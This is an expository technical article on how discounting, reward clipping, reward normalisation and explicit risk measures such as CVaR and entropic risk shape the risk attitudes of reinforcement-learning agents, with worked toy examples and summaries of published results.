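# How Discounting, Reward Design, Entropy Bonuses and Distributional Learning Shape the Risk Attitudes of Reinforcement Learners

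## What a risk attitude is and where a learner can get one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Engineers have used it to play video games, steer simulated cars and train language models. The usual objective is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This objective sounds neutral about risk because it rates a steady income and a lottery with the same average payout as equally good. But engineers also make many smaller choices to keep training stable, such as shrinking large rewards or giving distant rewards less weight, and these can leave the finished program cautious or reckless about the results that people care about.

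### States, actions, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the speed and lane of a car. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

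The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away adds 0.86 to the return.

The outcome of each action is partly random, so one policy can produce many different returns. The policy's expected return is the average of these possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A standard learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) call this objective "inherently risk-neutral" in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

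### Measuring an attitude to risk

An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks a gamble against a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. A risk-averse agent prefers the sure outcome, a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent has no preference. Strict neutrality can be counterintuitive. In an example from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a neutral agent is indifferent between a coin flip for +10 or −1 and one for +1,000,010 or −1,000,001, because both average 4.5.

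The certainty equivalent measures an agent's risk attitude toward a given gamble. It is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble, and it is below the gamble's average payoff for a risk-averse agent and above it for a risk-seeking one.

Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function, which measures how much an amount of something is worth to the chooser. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a choice between $900,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2 million. The gamble averages $1 million, so an agent that maximises expected dollars takes it, while most people would take the $900,000. A concave utility function, which flattens as it rises, can reproduce the human choice because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of dollars, the gamble's certainty equivalent,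 the certain sum the agent values equally, is only $500,000. A convex function, which steepens as it rises, has the opposite effect. If utility is the square of dollars, the certainty equivalent is about $1.41 million.

Another approach is to penalize the spread of outcomes directly. A designer can subtract some multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from the expected return. But this penalizes a surprising win as heavily as a surprising loss. Much of what people mean by caution is a dislike of the worst outcomes in particular, and Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on this kind of aversion.

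Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, isolates those outcomes. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(X) du

where q_u(X) is the level below which the outcome X falls with probability u. Entropic risk keeps every outcome in view but weights the bad ones exponentially. It is the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility function:

Entropic risk = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

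The agent is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when β is negative. When β is close to zero, the formula is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) derives the same expansion but uses positive β for the risk-seeking agent. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) warns that researchers often use the same name for a quantity of risk, where lower is better, and for its negative.

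### Three actions

We can compare the measures using an agent that chooses once among three actions. *Safe* always gives a reward of +0.5. *Hazard* gives +1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01. *Long shot* gives +20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Mean | Variance | CVaR, worst 10% | Entropic risk, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hazard | 0 | 99 | −9 | about −94.4 |
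| Long shot | 2 | 36 | 0 | about 0.105 |

A neutral agent ranks the options by their mean, with long shot first, then safe, then hazard. Both averse measures rank safe first. The CVaR of hazard is −9 because its worst 10% of cases include the 1% that pay −99 and another 9% that pay +1. The CVaR of long shot is 0 because its worst 10% of cases all pay zero.

A result from Noorani and colleagues explains the seemingly extreme figure of −94.4. An agent that is averse in the entropic sense behaves as though an opponent could change the odds against it, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In hazard, the opponent makes the disaster practically certain. The penalty for turning a 1% chance into a certainty is ln 100, or about 4.6, and −99 + 4.6 = −94.4. With β = 1 and a possible loss of 99, the agent therefore treats a 1% chance of the loss as almost as bad as a certain loss.

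A variance penalty can badly undervalue a gamble. Long shot cannot lose anything, but the small-β formula, applied at β = 1, values it at 2 − 18 = −16. Its exact entropic value is slightly above zero.

How risk-averse an agent must be to prefer safe to long shot depends on the risk measure. Under entropic risk, the agent switches to safe at β of about 0.21, and under CVaR it switches once it averages over less than about the worst 92% of cases. A risk-seeking agent with β = −1 values long shot at about 17.7 and hazard at about 0.99, so it prefers even hazard to safe.

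### The training return and the designer's outcome

All of these measures need an X, which in reinforcement learning can be either the return on which the agent trains or the designer's outcome, the quantity people care about, such as money, a game score or harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use separate functions for the designer's true preferences and the proxy that the agent maximises, because they argue that true preferences are too complex to write down exactly.

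When the reward differs from the quantity a designer cares about, an agent can be risk-neutral about the reward but not about that quantity, even if its code contains no explicit preference about risk. For example, a designer might care about dollars but set the reward to the square root of dollars. An agent that maximises expected reward will then turn down the $2 million coin flip for a sure $900,000. If the reward is the square of dollars instead, the agent will pass up a sure $1.4 million for the same coin flip.

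Self-driving research offers a real case. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much danger published reward functions would accept. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. They then looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

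G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

If arrival were worth +1, parking 0 and a crash −10, then p would be 10/11, and a maximiser would accept one crash for every ten completed trips.

The calculation was possible for nine published reward functions, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still be acceptable. That estimate is rough, one of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all of the projects used in training, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for such errors. The finding shows that an agent exactly risk-neutral about these returns would be reckless about collisions, though it does not show how any trained car drove.

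### Four ways in

A learner can get a risk attitude toward the designer's outcome from a change in the reward, a change in how it weights different times, an explicit risk measure, or the learning process.

Changing the reward is the most familiar of these. Engineers clip rewards to a fixed range, compress them, add bonuses and penalties, or end an episode early. Each of these can change an agent's risk attitude, but they can't produce every attitude a designer might want. Skalse and Abate proved that when γ is at least 0.5, no step-by-step reward can produce a return that is a concave utility of the original return across all possible histories, except by rescaling or shifting the original return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already won, and a reward that depends only on the current step can't account for past winnings.

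*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. If chance is equally likely to give either number, always choosing 1 yields a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always yields exactly 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean should choose the opposite, which requires remembering the first number. Adding a running total of rewards to the state solves part of the problem. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that reward design can then reproduce an objective if and only if it is an expected utility whose rankings stay the same when every outcome is multiplied by the discount factor. These limits don't apply to a choice made only once,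 as in the three-action example, where a designer can apply any utility function directly to the reward.

How an agent weights time matters because gains and losses often arrive at different times. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculated the best plans on a small grid where an agent commits to one of six targets. Nearer targets give their rewards sooner, and each target gives either a certain reward or one of two equally likely rewards. With γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent heads for a target that gives 70 or nothing, and a risk-averse agent, with entropic risk at β = 1.5, heads for a certain 20. When the powers of γ are replaced with hyperbolic weights, which fall quickly at first and slowly later, the risk-neutral agent heads for the nearest target, which gives 40 or nothing, and the risk-averse agent heads for the farthest, which gives 40 or 30. The best plan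 was different for each of the six combinations of three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of weights. Someone who saw only where the agents went could easily mistake impatience for an appetite for risk.

The same calculation uses an explicit risk measure, because the designer deliberately replaced the expectation with entropic risk. A designer who uses an explicit measure must also decide whether to apply it once to the whole return (static risk) or at every step (nested risk).

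The learning process is the least visible way in. Many learners keep an estimate of how good each action is and correct it by the prediction error, the gap between what they predicted and what they then observed. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass this error through a utility function before making the correction. One version, which Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. The estimate for long shot then settles at the value m where the two pulls balance:

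(1 − κ) × 0.1 × (20 − m) = (1 + κ) × 0.9 × m

With κ = 0 this gives the true mean, 2. With κ = 0.5 it gives about 0.71, and with κ = 0.8 about 0.24, and the agent switches to safe. The rewards and the discount factor are the same in all three cases. Shen and colleagues show that such an update amounts to optimising a particular risk measure, so the last two routes are not fully distinct. Entropy bonuses, which reward the agent for keeping its choices random, and methods that learn the whole distribution of returns also act through the learning process, but their effects on risk are harder to determine.

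### Known odds and ignorance

The table above is for an agent that knows the odds. A learner has to estimate them, and its mistakes can look like a risk attitude. An agent that tries hazard 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the −99. If it never does, it will value hazard at +1 and prefer it to safe. An agent that tries long shot ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no win, and it may then drop the best action on the list. Both agents may be risk-neutral, even though the first seems reckless and the second timid. Using a risk measure would not correct the first agent's mistake, because the CVaR of 50 rewards of +1 is also +1.

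Clatterbuck and colleagues separate aversion to unknown probabilities, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion, from aversion to bad outcomes at known probabilities. An agent can also be uncertain about what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built agents that treat the reward function as evidence about the designer's true objective, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, such as a new kind of terrain, the evidence is consistent with several objectives, so the agent plans cautiously with all of them in mind. It would still be cautious even if it knew exactly what would happen when it crossed the terrain.

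### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Derivations and exact calculations show what an ideal agent would do under stated assumptions, but not whether a neural network trained on limited data would behave similarly.

Controlled experiments can test this if they change one ingredient at a time and score the agent on something other than its training reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) follows this design, training agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments and then scoring them on the true reward. Noorani and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole of length 0.5, tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, and judged their robustness by the CVaR of the total reward. Such experiments can identify the cause of an effect, but only in systems small enough to control.

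Benchmark studies compare whole algorithms in richer settings such as Atari video games. They usually report average scores, which can rise either because learning became steadier or because the agent's attitude to risk changed. For instance, the Atari gains that Moghimi and colleagues report come from correcting how an earlier method handled time. These gains are good evidence that the correction helps, but they don't show which gambles the improved agents would accept.

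## Theory: how discounting changes the weight of delayed and uncertain outcomes

### Discounting as a chance that everything ends

The discount factor is a measure of patience, but it also has an exact reading as a probability of survival. Imagine an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting them, in a world that carries on to the next step with probability γ and otherwise ends for good. The agent is still there to collect the reward at step t with probability γ^t, so that reward adds γ^t·r_t to the average. Over all the steps, this gives the ordinary expected return:

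E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … until the end] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) shows that, for every policy, the discounted value equals the undiscounted value when the episode has a constant chance of ending at each step. A learner with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves exactly like an undiscounted learner that expects a 1% chance of the episode ending at each step.

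Such an agent lasts 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This number, called its horizon, is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 300 steps away keeps about 5%.

Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the world has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. That ending would cancel later harms as well as later rewards, so the agent gives less weight to both. This would be reasonable if the world really might end at those odds. But as Moghimi and colleagues point out, engineers often choose γ to stabilise training and tune it like any other setting. The agent then gives less weight to harms that people will still suffer in full, because of a danger that doesn't exist.

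Interpreting γ as the probability of surviving each step is equivalent to discounting only in expectation. With γ = 0.9, discounting reduces a reward of 1 at step 10 to a certain 0.349. Under the survival interpretation, the same reward is a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.349 and 0 otherwise. The means are equal, but under entropic risk with β = 1 the gamble is worth only about 0.249. A designer who adds an explicit risk measure therefore has to decide whether γ represents impatience or the risk of not surviving.

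### Late losses and late prizes

Suppose the hazard action pays its +1 at once, with probability 0.99, but its 1% chance of −99 arrives d steps later. Its expected return is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 × γ^d = 0.99(1 − γ^d)

The safe action gives an immediate reward of 0.5, so the agent prefers the hazard once γ^d falls below about 0.495. At γ = 0.99, this happens when the loss is delayed by 70 or more steps. Delay has the opposite effect on the long shot. If its prize of 20 is delayed by d steps, its value is 2γ^d, and the agent prefers the safe action once γ^d falls below 0.25.

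| γ | Horizon (steps) | Delay of the loss at which hazard beats safe | Delay of the prize at which safe beats long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70 | 138 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 703 | 1,386 |

The agent is risk-neutral about its discounted return in every row. A designer who counts all rewards equally, regardless of when they come, would see it accept a losing gamble in one case and turn down a winning one in the other. Discounting can therefore shift an agent's apparent risk attitude in either direction. The agent looks reckless when gains come early and losses come late, as when someone skips maintenance on a machine, and timid when the costs come first.

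### Uncertain timing

An agent can also gamble on when something happens. Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a time lottery. With γ = 0.9, compare a reward of 1 that comes at step 10 for certain with one that comes at step 5 or step 15 with equal odds:

Certain date: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

Random date: ½(0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵) ≈ ½(0.590 + 0.206) ≈ 0.398

The average delay is the same, but the agent prefers the random date because γ^t is a convex function of t. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, so arriving five steps early gains more than arriving five steps late loses. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, moving the reward from step 10 to step 5 raises the chance of surviving to collect it by 24 percentage points, while moving it to step 15 lowers that chance by only 14. The agent values the random date as much as a fixed date at about step 8.7.

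For a penalty of 1 the signs flip. The discounted value is −0.398 for the random date and −0.349 for the certain one, so the agent prefers the certain date. It also prefers any penalty to come later, which gives it an incentive to prolong an episode that ends in a penalty, much as a survival bonus would.

The effect is larger when the dates vary more widely relative to the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a gamble between steps 5 and 15 is worth only about 0.1% more than a certain step 10, while a gamble between steps 50 and 150 is worth about 13% more than a certain step 100. The reward function has no term for timing risk, so a designer could easily miss the effect. If a delivery has to arrive by step 12, the agent with γ = 0.9 will still choose the route that takes 5 or 15 steps and be late half the time.

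### How explicit risk aversion fades

A designer who worries about rare losses might replace the expected return with its entropic risk. Discounting weakens this kind of caution as an episode goes on. The derivation takes one line, starting from the definition of entropic risk and writing ER_β for the entropic risk at level β:

ER_β(γG) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βγG)] = γ × (−1/(βγ)) ln E[exp(−(βγ)G)] = γ·ER_βγ(G)

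The entropic risk of a discounted return at risk level β equals γ times the entropic risk of the undiscounted return at the smaller level βγ. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) prove this in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* and apply it at each step. An agent that starts with risk level β therefore judges the choices at step t with risk level βγ^t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

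This happens because entropic risk depends on units. Hau and colleagues note that someone guided by it can prefer one gamble when the profits are in dollars and another when the same profits are in cents. With β = 0.1, for example, an agent takes the long shot if the payoffs are in dollars but the safe action if they are in cents, because entropic risk treats a gamble over 2,000 cents as bigger than one over 20 dollars. Discounting shrinks later payoffs, much as switching to ever larger units would, so a late gamble looks small from the start of the episode. An agent with a smooth utility function is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles.

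The effect can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.99 can choose the safe action or the long shot, and the payoff comes immediately after the choice. At the first step it picks safe, because its β is far above the switching point of about 0.21. If it first gets the same offer at step 157 or later, its risk level has fallen below that point and it picks the long shot. The agent values hazard at about −94.4 at the first step, but at about −0.7 by step 458, when its risk level has fallen to 0.01. It still refuses hazard then, as even a neutral agent would, but it would give up far less to avoid it.

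The best policy for such an agent has to take account of the clock. Hau and colleagues show that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the time, but that it generally cannot ignore the time, even in an endless task. They also show how to approximate it: plan with the shrinking risk levels for T steps and then follow the best risk-neutral policy. The loss from doing this is at most

β·γ^(2T)·Δ²/8

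where Δ is the largest possible range of the return. With β = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, Δ is 100, and the bound drops below 0.01 only after 584 steps. The aversion can matter for several horizons before it becomes negligible.

Hau and colleagues also tested what happens when the risk level stays fixed during planning instead of shrinking. They simulated 100,000 episodes for each policy on five small problems, including machine replacement, inventory control and gambling. They scored the policies by entropic value at risk, a pessimistic approximation to CVaR built from entropic risk. Planning with a fixed level did worse on all five problems. The gap was trivial on one inventory problem (188 against 189) and large on a task about swimming up a river (217 against 303).

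A designer can keep the caution from fading by applying the risk measure afresh at every step. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) defines such a nested objective as

V = r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))

where ρ is the entropic risk over the next state, with the same β each time. An agent with β = 1 that follows this rule prefers safe to the long shot at every step. But the nested value depends on more than the distribution of the return. If the agent is to win or lose a prize at step 2, it values the prize more when it learns the result at step 1, because one round of discounting then shrinks the gamble before ρ applies. The static measure gives both cases the same value. Hau and colleagues warn that nested measures can even lead an agent to prefer more variable returns. In their tests a plain risk-neutral policy beat nested entropic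 risk on four of the five problems, though the score was a static measure, which the nested policy was not trying to maximise.

Another option is to remove the discount factor. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) shows that without discounting, a policy that does not depend on the time step can be optimal under both entropic risk and entropic value at risk. The result requires tasks whose total reward stays finite, for example because they eventually end.

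### Hyperbolic discounting and an unknown hazard

Exponential discounting corresponds to a known and constant danger. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 argument by the biologist Peter Sozou, ask what follows if the agent does not know how dangerous its world is. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the chance of surviving t steps is exp(−λt), and a known rate gives γ = exp(−λ). If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall chance of surviving t steps is

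∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have found in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. The weights fall more slowly as time passes because each step the agent survives is evidence that the hazard is low. After t steps, its estimate of the hazard has dropped from k to k/(1 + kt).

The slow decline of hyperbolic discounting matters most for extreme outcomes. If the hazard action's late loss is −99, an exponential agent with a known hazard of 0.05 starts to prefer that action to the safe one when the delay reaches 15 steps, and a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 does so at 21 steps. If the loss is a hundred times larger, the exponential agent switches at 107 steps, only 92 later than before, and the hyperbolic agent switches at 4,021.

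Hyperbolic weights also produce preference reversals. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. An exponential discounter must make the same choice both times. Fedus and colleagues also cite the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who derive such reversals from uncertainty about when a reward will come, without any risk of death.

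Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic learner using the fact that 1/(1 + kt) is a weighted average of exponential curves. Their agent learns a separate value for each of several discount factors and takes a weighted sum of those values. They first tested it in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has a hidden, randomly drawn hazard rate that sets the agent's risk of dying on the way. When the agent's k matched the true one, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor.

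The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agent's beliefs were wrong. When k was half its true value, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best exponential agent. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore valuable if the hazard is uncertain in roughly the way the agent assumes.

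The Atari results are weaker evidence for it. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard learner, in 14 of 19 games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an exponential one did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from learning over several horizons at once rather than from the hyperbolic preferences. Learning this way seems to help the network form useful internal features.

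Moghimi and colleagues also raise an objection to the method itself, which they take from a 2022 paper by Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl. The agent's policy depends only on the current state, so at every step it applies the weights for the start of an episode. Suppose the agent plans to wait for the $1.1 million on day 366. On day 365 it must choose between $1 million now and $1.1 million tomorrow. It applies its steep first-day discount and takes the smaller sum, so it never carries out its plan. Under the survival reading, the agent's mistake is that it has lived through 365 days and learned nothing from this about how safe the world is. The problem could not appear in Pathworld because the agent there decides only once.

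To act consistently, the agent must observe the current time step, because it needs to apply that step's discount factor. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the factor for one further step of delay rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 at step 9.

### Time and risk in the same agent

Moghimi and colleagues combine general discount weights with explicit risk measures. The full results from their six-target grid show why the two need separate controls. Target number n is 2n moves away. The best targets under each combination, with their values in brackets, are:

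| Risk attitude | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2: 70 or 0 (17.92) | Target 1: 40 or 0 (10.00) |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | Target 3: 40 or 10 (4.65) | Target 5: 70 or 20 (3.23) |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | Target 4: 20 for sure (4.19) | Target 6: 40 or 30 (2.79) |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to farther ones. Hyperbolic discounting penalizes extra delay more than exponential discounting does among the near gambles, where the neutral agent chooses, and less among the distant, safer rewards, where the averse agents choose.

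In the same numbers, risk aversion fades as targets get farther away. Under hyperbolic weights, going from neutral to β = 1.5 cuts the value of the nearest gamble by 95%, from 10 to 0.46. The farthest target loses only 4% of its value, partly because its two payoffs are close together and partly because discounting has shrunk the difference between them from 10 to less than 1.

Moghimi and colleagues prove that this fading occurs for any smooth, strictly increasing utility function, provided that rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. As time passes, the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral ranking. The proof uses the fact that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The remaining rewards, discounted from the start, span a smaller and smaller range, so the utility function is close to linear over them. For entropic risk, they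 also extend the error bound of Hau and colleagues to other discount functions by replacing the exponential tail with the total weight of all remaining steps.

The condition on the weights excludes plain hyperbolic discounting, because the sum of 1/(1 + kt) over all steps is infinite. Moghimi and colleagues keep the sum finite by switching to exponential discounting after a set point. Pure CVaR is a different kind of exception. If rewards are positive, the agent may eventually collect so much that no remaining choice can push its total below the CVaR threshold. It then becomes indifferent between actions rather than risk-neutral, and will accept even wasteful ones. Adding a small weight on the mean restores a preference for higher returns.

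The theorem identifies a problem for designers of agents that perform long tasks. Discounting from the first step makes late rewards and harms small in the agent's objective, but an accident at step 1,000 injures people as badly as one at step 1. Even an agent with strong initial risk aversion will give the later accident hardly more weight than its expected discounted harm.

A simulated investment problem tested the framework with agents that had to learn. Each agent started with a wealth of 100 and chose among 15 portfolios. It could buy a goal costing 100 halfway through or save for one costing 150 at the end, and the late goal was worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, risk-neutral agents bought the early goal in about 28% of episodes with γ = 0.99 and 44% with hyperbolic weights, which matches the predicted impatience. Agents that maximised the CVaR of the worst 10% were so risk-averse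 that discounting had little room to change their choices. They bought the early goal in 89% of episodes without discounting and 84% with hyperbolic weights, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Moghimi and colleagues' Atari test concerned time alone. They trained risk-neutral agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 games, with three runs per game. The agent that tracked the time beat the method of Fedus and colleagues in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Some of that improvement came from knowing the time. When the older method also received the time step, the new agent did better in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%. It also beat an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, with a median improvement of 51%, although the ordinary agent did not know the time. These scores add up clipped rewards, in which a large reward can count the same as a small one, so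 they are an imperfect guide to performance on the games' own scoring.

### The case for a low discount factor

Engineers have good reasons to accept a short horizon. If every reward includes independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the return is σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999. When an action's effects appear within a few steps, a longer horizon only adds noise that the action did not influence, so the agent needs about ten times as much data to tell two actions apart each time its horizon grows tenfold. Moghimi and colleagues cite earlier findings that training becomes slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

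A short horizon also limits overfitting, in which a learner fits noise in its data as if it were a real pattern. An agent that overestimates the reward at every step by ε overestimates the return by ε/(1 − γ), so a long horizon magnifies small errors. With little data, an agent that plans with a lower γ than its designer's can therefore find a better policy, even when the return is measured with the designer's γ.

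These advantages have little downside when consequences arrive well within the horizon, but a large one when a rare, large loss comes late. More data reduces sampling noise but does not fix this, because an agent with γ = 0.99 that knew the exact odds of hazard would still choose it when the loss was 70 steps away. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the variance about tenfold, but also cuts the delay at which hazard becomes attractive from 703 steps to 70.

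Learning over several horizons may ease this trade-off. In Atari tests by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent that learned values for ten discount factors but chose actions using only the values for the largest factor beat the ordinary γ = 0.99 agent in 30 of 50 games, by a median of about 10%. Training on the shorter horizons seems to have helped the network learn, but the gain was modest, and the experiments did not test for rare, delayed losses.

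## Theory: how clipping and compressing rewards hide large gains and losses

Discounting shrinks outcomes more the later they come. Engineers also shrink large outcomes, again mainly to make training easier.

### Why engineers clip rewards

Rewards can vary enormously in size, even within one task. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, they range from 10 points for a small pellet to 5,000 for a moving banana, as Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) note in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network normally adjusts its weights in proportion to its prediction error, so an error of 1,000 moves them 1,000 times as far as an error of 1. The step size controls how far each error moves the weights. If it is small enough to keep learning stable on large rewards, the network learns very slowly from small ones, but increasing it to speed up that learning can make the network unstable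 when rewards are large.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to +1, which keeps the errors small. DQN, an early deep learning agent for Atari games, clipped its rewards so that one step size would work across all the games, as Dann and Thangarajah (2021) explain in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*. However, clipping also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) give the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins hit. If that reward is clipped, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal.

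### Clipping as a utility function

Clipping amounts to giving the agent a utility function that is a straight line between −1 and +1 and flat everywhere else. The three actions then have these average rewards:

Hazard: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Safe: 0.5

Long shot: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

This is the reverse of the neutral order. Clipping cuts the long shot's prize from 20 to 1 and the hazard's loss from 99 to 1, so it undervalues both rare gains and rare disasters. The hazard's clipped average would still be 0.98 if the possible loss were a million. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes a loss of that size in the Atari game *Asterix*, where the score counter resets when it reaches a million and gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset, but clipping reduces the loss to 1.

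An agent trained on clipped rewards is risk-averse about large gains and risk-seeking about large losses. It prefers a sure +1 to a coin flip between +3 and 0, because the flip averages only 0.5 after clipping. It also prefers a coin flip between −3 and 0 to a sure −1, although the flip loses more on average before clipping.

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, has a similar S-shaped value curve. But the human curve keeps rising for larger gains and falling for larger losses, and it is steeper for losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25x^0.88. This gives the long shot a score of 1.40, safe 0.54 and the hazard −0.29, which is the order a risk-neutral agent would give. Prospect theory also gives extra weight to small probabilities, which would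 widen the gaps between these scores. Clipping lacks the features of prospect theory that make people wary of rare disasters.

The effect also depends on how the environment divides an outcome into steps. If the hazard's loss came as 99 separate rewards of −1, clipping would not change them, and without discounting the hazard's average would again be zero. A clipped agent also prefers two rewards of 1 to a single reward of 1,000.

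Clipping can also enter through the loss function, the formula that turns prediction errors into weight changes. DQN uses the Huber loss, which treats any error larger than 1 as if it were 1 when it adjusts the weights. Suppose an agent leaves its rewards unclipped but learns with this loss. Its estimate m for the hazard settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.99 × (1 − m) = 0.01 × 1

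This gives m ≈ 0.99, and the same calculation for the long shot gives 0.11. The agent again ranks the actions in reverse.

### Rescaling by mean and standard deviation

Engineers can also make rewards manageable by rescaling them. If μ is the mean reward and σ the standard deviation, each reward r becomes (r − μ)/σ. Over an episode of T steps, the return G becomes

G′ = [G − μ(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1))]/σ

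Dividing rewards by σ multiplies every return by the same positive number, so a risk-neutral agent ranks all policies as before. A rare loss shrinks in the same proportion as every other reward. Subtracting μ from each reward also leaves the ranking unchanged in a continuing task, which never ends, because every policy loses the same amount, μ/(1 − γ).

Subtracting a constant μ from every reward can change the ranking of routes when episodes vary in length. For example, without discounting, a route that gives a reward of 1 on each of three steps is better than a route that gives a reward of 2 on its only step, because the totals are 3 and 2. The mean of the four rewards is 1.25, and after subtracting it the longer route totals −0.75 and the shorter one +0.75. A positive μ penalizes the agent for each step it stays in the episode, while a negative μ rewards it for staying.

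Dividing rewards by σ can still change the choices of an agent guided by entropic risk, because entropic risk depends on the units of reward. CVaR scales in proportion to the rewards, so an agent guided by it makes the same choices after the division.

The ranking is also guaranteed only if the same σ applies to everything the agent compares. Some methods for training language models break this condition by normalising rewards separately within each group of answers. Pop-Art keeps updating μ and σ during training, but it avoids the problem by adjusting the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

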